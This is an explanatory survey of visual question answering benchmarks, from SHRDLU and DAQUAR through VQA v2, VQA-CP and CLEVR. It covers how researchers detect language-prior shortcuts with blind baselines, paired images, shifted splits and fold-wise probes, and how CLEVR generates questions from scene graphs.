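# Visual question answering and compositional reasoning benchmarks, and what still scenes leave untested

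## Questions about images: the task and the terms

In visual question answering (VQA), an artificial intelligence system receives an image and a question about it, and both the question and the system's answer are in ordinary language. The image might be a photograph of a kitchen and the question "How many chairs are there?" Researchers use the task mostly as a test. They collect images, questions and correct answers, run a system on the images and questions, and report the share it answers correctly.

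In *VQA* (2015), Antol, Agrawal and colleagues proposed the free-form version of the task, in which people may ask anything about a picture. Among their examples, "How many bikes are there?" requires detecting and counting objects, "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" requires some knowledge of food, and "Does this person have 20/20 vision?" requires an inference, presumably from a pair of glasses. Other versions offer a list of candidate answers, allow only yes or no, or present a sentence about the image with a word missing.

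Older computer vision tasks have one fixed question. A program that outlines the objects in a picture always outlines objects, and only the picture changes. Wu, Teney and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Visual Question Answering*, an early survey of the field, that a VQA program receives the question only at run time, so its designer cannot know in advance which operations the answer will require. They thought this brought the task closer to general image understanding.

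Visual question answering appealed to researchers partly because they were dissatisfied with image captioning, the task of writing a sentence that describes a picture. Captioning systems had improved quickly, but Antol and colleagues suspected that the improvement meant less than it seemed to. A system could produce a reasonable caption from a coarse idea of the scene and statistics about which words tend to follow which. A caption can also stay vague. "A man in a kitchen" is true of many photographs, and a system can produce it without registering details that researchers could ask about, such as the clock on the wall.

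The other attraction of VQA was that it was easier to score, and this may have mattered more. Two good captions of the same picture can have almost no words in common, so it is hard for a program to grade them. Many questions about images need only a one- to three-word answer, which a program can compare with people's answers. Wu and colleagues wrote that captions could in principle test image understanding equally well, and that VQA's advantage was practical.

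Visual question answering traces back to SHRDLU, an MIT program that held typed conversations about toy blocks on a simulated table. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described how it took instructions to move the blocks and answered questions about them. Much later, Malinowski and Fritz (2014), in *A Multi-World Approach to Question Answering about Real-World Scenes*, released DAQUAR, a set of questions about photographs of real indoor scenes. It was still the only public dataset of its kind when *Exploring Models and Data for Image Question Answering* (2015) appeared. The far larger VQA dataset followed the same year. Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, replaced photographs with computer-drawn shapes and used a program to generate the questions. Hudson and Manning (2019), in *GQA*, used generated questions with photographs. Vo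 recounts in *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) that researchers in those years tended to engineer a separate system for each task and train it on a fairly small dataset. General-purpose vision-language models have since replaced those systems.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In Vo's account, the usual design has a visual encoder, which turns the image into a sequence of vectors, and a language model that uses those vectors as it generates text. Developers train it on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web, so answering questions about a picture is only one of its uses. In *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025) trace the development of visual tests from simple recognition through the VQA dataset and GQA to today's expert-level exams. They argue that researchers kept writing new tests because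 models often scored well on the old ones despite basic weaknesses.

### A cube, a sphere and a cylinder

In an example scene, a red metal cube, a blue rubber sphere and a green cylinder stand in a straight row on a table, with ten centimeters between neighbors. Seen from the front, they are in that order from left to right, and nothing is moving.

An attribute is a property of one object, such as its color or material. A relation holds between objects: the cube is left of the sphere, and the sphere is on the table. ("Left" means left as the camera sees it.) A scene graph is a list of the objects in a scene with their attributes and the relations between them. It takes its name from the way people draw it, with a dot for each object and an arrow for each relation. For the three objects on the table it could look like this:

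| Object | Color | Material | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | red | metal | on the table; left of the sphere; left of the cylinder |
| Sphere | blue | rubber | on the table; left of the cylinder |
| Cylinder | green | not recorded | on the table |

The gap in the last row is deliberate. When a computer draws the picture from a scene graph, the graph can be complete, and Johnson and colleagues note that it could then replace a system's vision, giving the system "perfect sight". For a photograph, people have to write the graph, and they leave things out. Wu and colleagues compared answers with scene graphs in Visual Genome, a large collection of annotated photographs, and found that only about 40 percent of the answers directly matched anything in the graphs.

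Answering the question "What color is the thing left of the sphere?" for this scene means finding the sphere, finding the object to its left, and reading off that object's color, which is red. A question like this, whose answer needs several simple steps combined, is called compositional. A longer example is "Is the thing left of the sphere the same color as the thing right of it?" Answering it means finding the objects on both sides of the sphere, reading off their colors, and comparing them, and the answer is no. However long the chain of steps gets, each step either looks something up in the table above or compares things already looked up, so a program that has the scene graph and the right chain of steps can answer without the picture.

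The scene graph does not fully answer the question "What will the sphere touch if the cube is pushed toward it?" The sphere already touches the table, and the cube will reach it first, but the graph has no entry for whether the sphere will then hit the cylinder. Suppose the cylinder is 10 centimeters away, and the push sends the sphere toward it at 30 centimeters per second. If a rolling sphere slows at a constant rate *a* from a starting speed *v*, it travels *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. On a smooth tabletop where the sphere loses 15 centimeters per second every second, it could roll 30 centimeters, so it hits the cylinder. On felt, where it loses 90, it stops after 5 centimeters. The answer to the push question therefore depends on the tabletop, even though the scene graph and the answer to the color question are the same in both cases.

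Three more terms describe what the graph lacks. The state of a world is everything about it at one moment that bears on what can happen next. In this scene that includes the positions of the objects, and also their weights and the fact that they are at rest. An action is something an agent does that may change the state, such as the push. The dynamics are the rule that gives the next state from the present state and the action. MIT's *Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of course notes on choosing actions step by step, gives the rule in its general form, with room for chance:

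T(s, a, s′) = Pr(Sₜ = s′ | Sₜ₋₁ = s, Aₜ₋₁ = a)

T is the probability that the world will next be in state s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. On the smooth table, with the push described above, applying the rule repeatedly leads with certainty to a state in which the sphere touches the cylinder. In a less predictable world, the probability would be spread over several outcomes, including one in which the sphere veers off and misses.

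The felt can fairly be counted as part of the state, and a better scene graph would mention it, but that graph still would not give the distance the sphere will roll. One could also add the outcome of every possible push, though someone would first need the rule to work those outcomes out.

A correct answer to the push question is weak evidence that a system has any such rule. Once the cube is ruled out, the cylinder is the only object left to name, so a system could answer by elimination.

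### SHRDLU and DAQUAR

*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) describes SHRDLU, a program that stored simple statements about the current state of a scene, such as "B1 is a block," "B1 is red," and "B1 supports B2." These statements are in effect a scene graph, and the program worked from them directly, so it never had to interpret an image. Winograd also wrote procedures for acting on the blocks, which changed the stored statements. To clear the top of a block, the program checked whether anything rested on it, moved that thing away, and repeated this until the top was bare. To grasp one block while the hand held another, it first had to find an empty spot on the table, move the hand there, and put the held block down.

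In the sample conversation that Winograd printed, the user asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and the program replies that it does not know. It had searched the scene and found no example, and Winograd explains that it had "no way of looking into the details of its programs". The user then tells it to stack up two pyramids, and the simulated robot tries and fails. The procedures determined what could happen on the table, but the question-answering part could not consult them. The program handled questions about the past better because it kept a record of its moves. For example, it could report what the red cube had supported before the hand cleared it.

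Winograd warned that a program's author can choose a problem so carefully that a simple special-purpose solution will work, making the output look cleverer than the program is. Johnson and colleagues later counted Winograd's own program, SHRDLU, among the first demonstrations of how brittle hand-programmed understanding can be.

For DAQUAR, Malinowski and Fritz asked five in-house participants to write questions and answers about 1,449 still images of real rooms, which came with depth measurements. The participants produced 12,468 question-answer pairs, about nine per image. Each answer had to be a basic color, a number, an object from a list of 894 categories, or a set of these. Malinowski and Fritz presented the result as a modern attempt at a visual Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by its replies.

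Their own system for the task also worked from a list of facts, but it had to get the facts out of the image and could easily get them wrong. Software divided the image into segments and gave each segment a probability for every kind of object it might be. One full choice of labels makes one possible list of facts, which they call a world, W. The question likewise has several possible readings, and each reading T is a small query that a program can run on a world. The probability of an answer A, for a question Q and a segmented image S, adds up over all of them:

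P(A | Q, S) = Σ_W Σ_T P(A | W, T) · P(W | S) · P(T | Q)

An answer scores well if many likely worlds produce it under likely readings of the question, even when no single world is certain. The number of worlds to sum over grows quickly with the number of segments in the image. With the 37 object classes that Malinowski and Fritz's segmentation software could distinguish, an image of just three segments has 37³, or 50,653, possible worlds. They therefore sampled worlds at random, using 25 in their experiments.

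DAQUAR also had two problems that the field still faces. First, people tend to ask about the same few prominent things, which helps a system that guesses. "Table" and "chair" turn up more than 400 times among the answers. Second, even a one-word answer can be hard to mark, as when the reference answer is "box" and the system answers "carton". Malinowski and Fritz gave partial credit according to how close two words sit in a taxonomy. A year later, Antol and colleagues avoided scoring by word similarity because it tends to group words that a test has to distinguish, such as "left" and "right" in a question about where a cube stands.

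The VQA dataset, CLEVR and GQA also ask about still scenes, and researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some see an advantage in still scenes. Johnson and colleagues kept theirs simple so that recognition would be easy and the test could isolate reasoning. Others hold that such tests leave out what an agent most needs to know, which is what its actions will do. Suglia, Konstas and Lemon (2023) reviewed 50 datasets in *Visually Grounded Language Learning* and concluded that a system needs a body in an environment to grasp the meaning of situations and events. VLMs have complicated the argument. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) credits them with broad knowledge of how the world behaves, even though nothing in their training objective refers to actions. *DynaPix* (2026), however, cites recent studies in which VLMs described scenes far better than they predicted what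 came next.

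## Collecting questions about photographs and checking them for shortcuts

Antol and colleagues built the VQA dataset on 204,721 photographs and 50,000 clip-art scenes. The photographs came from COCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday scenes with several objects in each. The clip-art scenes were assembled from a set of 20 paper-doll people, over 100 objects and 31 animals. Software in 2015 was still unreliable at recognizing things in photographs, so the clip art was meant for researchers who wanted to work on reasoning without solving recognition first.

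Crowd workers wrote three questions for each picture. In trials, Antol and colleagues had asked workers for questions that would trouble a toddler, an alien or a "smart robot", and the robot version produced the most varied and interesting questions. The final instructions described a robot that could name every object, knew where everything was, and recognized colors, textures and facial expressions. Workers had to stump this robot with a question that nobody could answer without the image. They also saw the questions already asked about the picture, which discouraged repeats. In total, they wrote 614,163 questions about photographs and 150,000 about clip art.

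Ten other workers then answered each question with a brief phrase. Antol and colleagues wanted ten answers because people may disagree, or may agree but use different words, such as "white" and "off-white". Questions about photographs received an average of 2.7 different answers each. About 89 percent of the answers for photographs were a single word. About 38 percent of the questions had a yes-or-no answer, and 12 percent had a number as the answer.

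A system's answer gets credit according to how many annotators gave exactly the same answer. If n did, its accuracy is min(n/3, 1), so three matches earn full marks. Before comparing answers, the scoring program converts them to lower case, turns number words into digits, and removes punctuation and articles. It repeats the calculation for every set of nine of the ten annotators and takes the average. This makes system scores comparable with human scores, since a person's own answer can only be compared with the other nine.

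The averaging changes the numbers slightly. Suppose n of the ten people gave the system's answer. In n of the ten sets, the person left out is one of those n, and n − 1 matches remain. In the other 10 − n sets, all n matches remain. So

accuracy = [n · min((n − 1)/3, 1) + (10 − n) · min(n/3, 1)] / 10

For n = 1 this gives (1 · 0 + 9 · ⅓)/10, or 0.3. Two matches give 0.6, three give 0.9, and four or more give 1.0.

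This rule has some odd consequences for VQA scores. When six annotators wrote "yes" and four wrote "no", both answers get full marks. When all ten annotators gave different answers, no answer can score above 0.3, so even a perfect system would score below 100 percent. "Joyful" scores zero if every annotator wrote "happy". A system that always produced the most popular wording would outscore the average annotator, even if it were no better than people at interpreting images.

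The dataset also has a multiple-choice version with 18 options per question. Some of the wrong options come from people who answered without seeing the picture. These are good decoys because a sensible guesser would pick them.

### The blind baseline

Antol and colleagues also used those guesses as a first check on their own questions. They scored people who had only the question, people who had the question and a one-sentence caption, and people who had the image. They then ran a similar comparison with neural networks. The network in the table below used an LSTM, a component that processes a sentence word by word. Its blind version received only the question. All figures are percentages for photographs.

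| Who answered | What they were given | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | question | 40.8 | 67.6 | 25.8 | 21.2 |
| People | question and caption | 57.5 | 79.0 | 39.7 | 44.4 |
| People | question and image | 83.3 | 95.8 | 83.4 | 72.7 |
| LSTM network | question | 48.8 | 78.2 | 35.7 | 26.6 |
| LSTM network | question and image | 53.7 | 78.9 | 35.2 | 36.4 |

Their best model, the network that received images, scored 54.06 percent on the main test set, almost two-thirds of human accuracy. A network without images scored only about five points lower. Adding the image raised accuracy by less than one point on yes/no questions and lowered it slightly on number questions, but it helped considerably on the rest. In a simpler network that ignored word order, the image raised accuracy on "What sport" questions from 38 to 81 percent but lowered it on "How many" questions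 from 44 to 40 percent.

Without seeing the images, the network also beat people by about eight points. The comparison is rough because the network and the people answered different portions of the test data, but the lead is large enough to need an explanation. The network had trained on many of the dataset's questions and answers, so it could learn what this crowd tended to ask and how it tended to answer, while the people had only general knowledge.

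In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) listed some of these language priors, the regularities between a question's wording and its answer that let a system guess without looking at the picture. "Tennis" is the right answer to 41 percent of the questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those that begin "How many". For questions that begin "Do you see a", a system that always answers "yes" scores 87 percent. Part of the cause was that workers wrote the questions while looking at the picture, and people seldom ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture unless they can see one.

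Test designers should run the blind baseline first, since it is the easiest check. Some even cruder baselines are also worth running. Always answering "yes" scores 29.7 percent on the VQA dataset, and giving the most popular answer for each type of question scores 36.2 percent. Apart from not seeing the image, the blind network should be as similar as possible to the sighted one, as it was in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, so that the difference between their scores comes from the image and not from a better design.

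### Two images for every question

If a question has the same answer on nearly every image, a designer can look for an image on which the answer is different. Goyal and colleagues created VQA v2 by doing this for the whole VQA dataset. For each question and image, they used a neural network's image features to find the 24 most similar photographs in COCO. A worker then chose one on which the question still made sense but had a different answer. For "What is the woman doing?", for example, a picture without a woman did not qualify. Ten new people then answered the question for the chosen image.

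A blind system has to give the same answer for both images in a pair, so it will normally get one of them wrong. The answers have to be balanced within each question because, even if "yes" and "no" were equally common across the dataset, a system could still learn that questions beginning "Is there a clock" nearly always have the answer "yes". A program that generates its own questions, as CLEVR's does, can balance the answers as it generates them, but with photographs somebody has to find the second picture.

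For VQA v2, workers were asked to pick a similar photograph that would change the answer to a question. They chose "not possible" for 22 percent of the questions, sometimes because the object was so small that the similar photographs did not include it, and sometimes because a different answer is rare, as with a banana that is not yellow. In about 9 percent of cases, the new annotators' most common answer was the same as the old one. VQA v2 is therefore only partly balanced, though at about 1.1 million image-question pairs it is nearly twice the size of the original.

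Goyal and colleagues took models trained on the original dataset and tested them on the balanced one. The blind model fell from 48.2 to 41.4 percent. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, fell from 60.4 to 54.2 percent, and on yes/no questions alone it lost almost 11 points. Goyal and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to exploit language priors, and the similar losses of the blind and sighted models support this. But workers had picked the new images from a list of near neighbors of the old ones, which made the two harder to tell apart. That difficulty may explain some of the sighted models' loss.

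Training on the full balanced dataset brought MCB back up to 59.1 percent, but the blind model reached only 43.0 percent. Access to the image now added about 16 points, compared with 12 on the original dataset. This improved the test, though 43 percent is still high for a model that cannot see the image.

The pairs also allow a stricter score, the share of pairs for which a system answers correctly for both images. HieCoAtt, another network of the time, had an accuracy of about 50 percent on the balanced questions after training on the original dataset, but it got both images right in only 13.5 percent of pairs. It gave the same answer for both images in 60 percent of pairs, and still did so in 49 percent after training on balanced data. Researchers who build such pairs should report this score alongside ordinary accuracy, because it shows when a system barely responds to a change of image.

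Pairing pictures would also improve the question about pushing the cube into the sphere. One picture could show the smooth tabletop and the other the felt. A system that names the cylinder by elimination would then get one wrong.

### Changing the answer frequencies between training and test

VQA v2's training and test questions still had similar answer frequencies, so any priors that had survived the balancing still helped models at test time. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (Agrawal, Batra and colleagues, 2017) introduced the VQA-CP ("changing priors") datasets, in which relying on priors learned in training hurts accuracy. They contain the same images, questions and answers as the two versions of the VQA dataset, but divide them differently between training and test.

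They first grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" go into one group if both answers are "white", but the same question about a black dog goes into another. They then put each whole group into either the training set or the test set, until the test set held about a third of the data. A system might therefore see mostly white and red things in training and have to answer "black" in the test. The procedure also ensured that training covered nearly all the test vocabulary. In the version based on VQA v2, 99 percent of the distinct content words in test questions also occur in training, so unfamiliar words do little to explain a system's failures.

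On the version based on VQA v2, the blind LSTM's accuracy fell from 43.0 percent under the ordinary division to 16.0 percent under the new one. SAN, a widely used network that weights the relevant parts of the image, fell from 52.0 to 25.0, and MCB fell from 59.7 to 36.3. On yes/no questions, MCB scored 41 percent. A system that couldn't use the image would score about 50 percent, so MCB must have been relying on answer frequencies from training, which the new division makes misleading by design.

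The ranking of the models also changed. SAN did slightly better than a network assembled from modules on the ordinary split, but worse on the new one. Reporting results on only one split can therefore determine which of two designs looks better to the reader.

VQA-CP soon became the standard test of whether a VQA system could answer without relying on priors, and researchers published many methods that steadily improved on it. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) reviewed these methods in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* and found much of the progress suspect. One problem is that the shift between training and test answers is predictable. If all the "yes" answers to some type of question are in the training set, the test answers are mostly "no". A method can score well by learning which answer was common in training and avoiding it.

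To demonstrate this, they built deliberately useless systems. One ignored the image and picked answers at random, with probabilities inversely proportional to their frequencies in the training data. If 80 percent of the training answers for a type of question were "yes" and 20 percent "no", it answered "yes" 20 percent of the time and "no" 80 percent. Another used an ordinary trained network but always discarded its highest-scoring answer. On some types of question, simple methods like these, including one that answered at random, beat the best published results.

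VQA-CP came without a validation set, the separate data on which researchers normally choose settings and decide when to stop training, and almost all of them had used the test set for this. Choosing settings by test score favors methods that invert the training frequencies, though few researchers had intended to cheat. Teney and colleagues showed that the choice of settings and stopping point had a very large effect on scores for yes/no and number questions.

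The usual check for whether a method harmed ordinary performance also failed. Researchers retrained the method on VQA v2 and reported that score, but the answers in VQA v2 are more balanced, so a method that works by inverting answer frequencies has little to invert there and looks harmless. When Teney and colleagues tested their VQA-CP models, without retraining them, on data with the same answer frequencies as the training set, accuracy dropped significantly.

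The original finding that the 2017 models relied on priors still holds, since nobody had yet tuned those models to the shift. But a changed-frequency test quickly becomes unreliable once its construction is public. Designers who use one should supply a validation set with its own shift, keep the direction of the test's shift unpredictable, and require evaluating the same trained model on both the ordinary and the shifted test.

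### Training a blind model on the test

Most benchmarks for VLMs have no training set. They consist of a few hundred or a few thousand test questions, which developers use to test models trained on other data. A designer can still run a language model on the questions without the images, but this only identifies questions the model can already answer. The test may also contain patterns the model has had no chance to learn.

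Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, proposed letting a blind language model learn a test's shortcuts before the test is released. They randomly divide the questions into five parts, or folds, train the model on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four folds, and score it on the fifth. After five rounds, the model has answered every question without having trained on that question. They then subtract the score the same model gets without this training. The difference estimates how much one can learn from the test's own regularities.

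The language model was Qwen2-7B, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Its score on a multiple-choice question is the probability it assigns to the right option, and on a numerical question it scores higher the closer its answer is to the correct number.

| Benchmark | Blind score before training | Blind score after training on other folds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
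| CV-Bench (still images) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar (chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME (general video) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU (college-level exam questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

The gains were largest on VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which both generate questions from templates. The model could have learned patterns in the answers. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". Some questions in CV-Bench are about which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

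An ordinary blind test, without training, would have missed much of this. Before training, the blind score was 25.5 on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and 24.2 on MMStar, both about what guessing among four options would give. Training raised the VSI-Bench score by 13.6 points and the MMStar score by 5.4.

Brown and colleagues' probe trains on the test answers, which no honest competitor would do, and they acknowledge that it is a stress test rather than a measure of ordinary performance. But a model can learn the same patterns from other data. Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 new questions from VSI-Bench's templates, using different rooms, and trained a video model, LLaVA-Video-7B, on them with the videos included. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points, which would normally be taken as a sign of better spatial understanding. Without the videos, the trained model still scored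 18.8 points higher than the untrained model did without them. This result is the best reason to take the probe seriously, because generating extra training data from a benchmark's templates is a legitimate practice.

The probe also gives each question x a bias score, s(x), which is the blind model's score on that question when it was in the held-out fold. If the model gives the right option a probability of 0.9, then s(x) is 0.9 and the question is probably answerable without the image. To see why, the designer can check the probability the model gave the right option before training. If it was already 0.85, the model was mostly using knowledge it already had. If it was 0.25, the model learned the answer from patterns in the other test questions. Brown and colleagues write the difference between the two scores as Δs(x), here 0.05 or 0.65.

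A designer can then rewrite the worst questions, collect more varied answers, or delete questions. Brown and colleagues describe an automatic method that deletes a batch of the highest-scoring questions, runs the probe again, and repeats. It has to repeat because deleting questions changes the answer frequencies. If most counting answers are "2" and the designer removes enough of them, another number becomes the best guess.

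Hand-written filters for each type of question removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions to produce the published trimmed version, VSI-Bench-Debiased. The trained LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score, measured without video, fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with video fell from 57.1 to 48.7. The blind score would be expected to fall after removing the questions that are easiest to guess, so the gap between the two scores is more informative. It widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average. Automatic deletion within each question type, at the same rate, gave a gap of 14.1 to 14.7.

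The trimming removed 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2 percent of the easy ones. The trimmed test therefore covers a different mix of abilities, and Brown and colleagues advise against using it as a direct replacement for the original. The gap widened a lot only for the two models that had been best at answering blind. The researchers also did not rerun the probe on the finished version, so their experiments don't show whether the trimming created new patterns.

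The gains are approximate, and the CV-Bench figure varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs. When several questions concern the same room, random folds let the model learn about the room from one question and use that information on another. Keeping all questions about a room in the same fold reduced the VSI-Bench gain only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, but a designer should still report both figures. The whole procedure took only 36 minutes for VSI-Bench on a single high-end GPU.

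### What a high blind score proves

On MMMU the blind model learned nothing from the other folds, yet Brown and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a much stronger model, correctly answered 52.3 percent of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions without the image. *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gave only the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks to five other models from different companies, with eight attempts per question. The models averaged 51.2 percent on MMMU and 66.7 percent on AI2D, which asks about diagrams.

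Yuan and colleagues removed the 9,465 questions (40.7 percent of the total) on which average blind accuracy was above 50 percent, or above 80 percent for yes/no questions. They then removed questions that nearly all models got right with the image and questions with faulty answers, leaving 7,262. Average scores for 27 models were about 20 points lower on the remaining questions, although removing the easy questions would have lowered them anyway. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The text-solvable questions had therefore done little harm to comparisons between models, but they matter much more if a reader takes a score of 75 percent to mean that a model can interpret three pictures out of four.

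Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why a question may be answerable from its text alone. The wording or the options may give the answer away, or the model may already know it. A giveaway is a fault in almost any test, but prior knowledge is harder to judge. MMMU sets out to test college-level expertise, and a student who can answer an exam question without looking at the figure has not cheated. For tests of vision, Brown and colleagues are stricter and count anything that makes the image redundant as a shortcut. This includes remembered facts, as when a model answers "How tall is the refrigerator?" from the usual height of refrigerators. Their definition is reasonable for a benchmark that claims to measure spatial perception, but it would be strange for a test of general competence, which includes knowing such facts.

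A high blind score proves that the test's ordinary score overstates how much of its result depends on vision. It does not prove that the questions are bad, or that a model ignored the image when it had one, since a person who can guess that a banana is yellow may still look at the banana.

Sorting questions individually is better, though it requires human annotators. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had annotators try 1,000 questions each from ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench under controlled conditions and record whether the text alone was enough, the image alone, either one, or only both together. They used the labels to check an automatic method, but a designer could use the same four categories directly. A test of reasoning about images should consist mainly of questions that need both the text and the image.

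Automatic sorting needs more care than it usually gets, because models sometimes guess correctly. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) ran three models on MMStar with and without the images. On 303 of the 1,500 questions, or 20.2 percent, the models were exactly as accurate without the image as with it. Chance could account for most of these ties. When the researchers shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times, ties still occurred on 17.0 percent of questions on average. The result therefore doesn't show that a fifth of MMStar can do without its images. Only the remaining 3.2 percentage points need another explanation, and prior knowledge is a plausible one, since they came mostly from mathematics and science questions.

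On 164 of the 303 ties, all three models were wrong both with and without the image, so most ties are not evidence that the question could be answered without it. All three models answered correctly without the image on only 26 of the ties.

Luck also affects Yuan and colleagues' filter. A model that favors option B may choose it in all eight attempts, so the attempts are not independent guesses. Some of the 9,465 questions the filter removed probably need their images.

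A low blind score can mislead too, because a model may give no answer instead of guessing. In Degtiarev and colleagues' blind runs, 67.5 percent of the responses from GPT-5-nano contained no usable answer, against 1.1 percent for the small open model Ristretto-3B. Scoring these responses as errors makes a test look more dependent on vision than it is. Researchers should always report the number of unusable answers next to the blind score.

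Scores without images also depend on which model is tested. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) compared LLaVA, a VLM, with Vicuna, the language model it was built on, using questions that had never had images. LLaVA consistently did worse. Brown and colleagues found that blind scores on MMMU rise with the size of the language model. A designer who wants to know how much of a test can be solved from text alone should therefore try a strong language model as well as a VLM, and repeat the check when stronger language models appear.

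It is possible to write questions that models can rarely answer without the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write new questions about 540 images from 21 benchmarks, in one version from the image alone, without the original question. Six open models scored between 1 and 9 percent when they had to answer without the images. But human reviewers had to correct 43 percent of Gemini's answers to the questions written from the image alone. A question that depends on the image is of little use if its answer key is wrong, so the time saved in writing such questions goes into checking them.

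The same six models could rarely answer the original questions about these images without seeing them, scoring 5 to 9 percent compared with 40 to 69 percent with the images. This seems inconsistent with the MMGist results, since AI2D was one of the sources. Singla and colleagues used a different selection of questions and smaller models, and either could explain part of the difference. The discrepancy is another reason to report how a blind score was obtained when quoting it.

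Checks that remove the image cannot detect shortcuts that use it. A system that answers the push question by elimination uses the picture to identify which objects are there. Without the picture it might fail completely, and the question would then pass a blind test easily, even though the system never estimated how far anything would roll.

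## Generating questions from a known scene: CLEVR and GQA

Blind baselines and paired images find faults in questions that people have already written. A designer who generates questions from a complete scene graph can prevent many of these faults, because a program can work out each answer and check for shortcuts before any system is tested. Johnson and colleagues built CLEVR this way. The name stands for Compositional Language and Elementary Visual Reasoning and alludes to Clever Hans, a horse of the 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching.

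### From a random scene to a finished question

A CLEVR scene contains three to ten objects. Each is a large or small cube, sphere or cylinder, made of shiny metal or matte rubber, in one of eight colors, which allows 96 kinds of object. A program picks the objects and their positions at random, but makes sure that no two objects intersect, that each is at least partly visible, and that their centers are far enough apart in the picture to leave little doubt about which of two objects is further left. Blender, a 3D graphics program, then draws the picture, with the lights and camera in slightly different places each time. The scene graph is complete because the program chose every object before Blender drew it.

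Johnson and colleagues found it hard to generate spatial questions that matched the way people use words like "behind", so they settled for a simple definition. They project the camera's viewing direction onto the ground and count one object as behind another if it is further along that direction, regardless of how far apart the objects are or how far one is off to the side.

Every question comes with a functional program, which consists of the following functions:

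| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| scene | all objects in the scene |
| filter | the objects in a set that have a given size, color, material or shape |
| unique | the one object in a set; if the set has none or several, it flags the question as faulty |
| relate | all objects left of, right of, behind or in front of a given object |
| same | all other objects with the same size, color, material or shape as a given object |
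| and, or | the objects that are in both of two sets, or in either |
| query | the size, color, material or shape of one object |
| count, exist | the number of objects in a set, or whether there are any |
| equal, less, greater | yes or no, from comparing two numbers |
| equal size, color, material or shape | yes or no, from comparing two attributes |

None of CLEVR's functions moves an object, so its programs cannot represent a question like "What will the sphere touch if someone pushes the cube?"

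To generate a question, the software first chooses one of 90 question families. Each family has a program with blanks and, on average, four ways of putting that program into words. One family has the wording "How many COLOR MATERIAL things are there?" If the color is red and the material is left empty, the question becomes "How many red things are there?" and the program becomes `count(filter_color(red, scene()))`. Running the program on the scene graph gives the answer.

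The hard part is filling in the blanks. A family can have up to 19 blanks, enough to describe four objects by size, color, material and shape and to name three relations between them. If a description may omit any attribute, there are about 700 billion ways to fill 19 blanks, and most make no sense for a given scene. The software therefore uses a depth-first search. It fills in one blank at a time, checks the unfinished question against the scene graph, and goes back a step when it reaches a dead end. In a scene without spheres, for example, it skips questions about things to the right of "the sphere".

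The search also has to avoid ill-posed or degenerate questions. "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" is ill-posed if several cubes are to the right of the sphere, because "the cube" could mean any of them. It is degenerate if the scene contains only one cube, because a system can then find the cube without locating the sphere.

Finally, the software discards some questions with common answers until the answers within each family are about equally frequent. Counting questions are only partly balanced, because scenes have at most ten objects and so contain few groups of eight or nine to ask about.

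CLEVR has 100,000 images and 999,968 questions, 853,554 of them unique. The test set has 15,000 of the images and 149,988 of the questions. About 17,000 test questions also occur in the training set, but with different images, so a memorized answer may well be wrong. Johnson and colleagues released the generation code, and the scene graphs and programs for the training and validation images. Other researchers have used these to make their own tests.

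### Effective questions

One of Johnson and colleagues' example scenes has a large brown cube at the back, a gray cylinder in front of it, and a small brown cube in front of the cylinder. The program for "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" runs in seven steps:

| Step | Function | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | scene | large cube, cylinder, small cube |
| 2 | filter: cylinder | cylinder |
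| 3 | unique | cylinder |
| 4 | relate: behind | large cube |
| 5 | filter: cube | large cube |
| 6 | unique | large cube |
| 7 | query: color | brown |

There are two cubes, and only the words "behind the cylinder" tell them apart, so the question is not degenerate. But both cubes are brown, so a system that ignored the cylinder and named the color of either cube would still be right.

Johnson and colleagues detect this by shortening the program. Starting from the innermost function, they replace a function's input with the whole scene, run the remaining program, and check whether the answer is still the same. During this test, "unique" passes on any number of objects, and the other functions handle every object they receive.

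Without the filter for cylinders, the program finds everything that is behind something else, which is the large cube and the cylinder. The second filter keeps the cube, so the answer is still brown. Without the relation, the program finds both cubes, and the answer is brown again. Without the filter for cubes, it returns the colors of all three objects, brown and gray, which is wrong. The shortest program that works has four functions and amounts to "What color is the cube?" Johnson and colleagues call this the effective question, and the number of functions in it the effective size.

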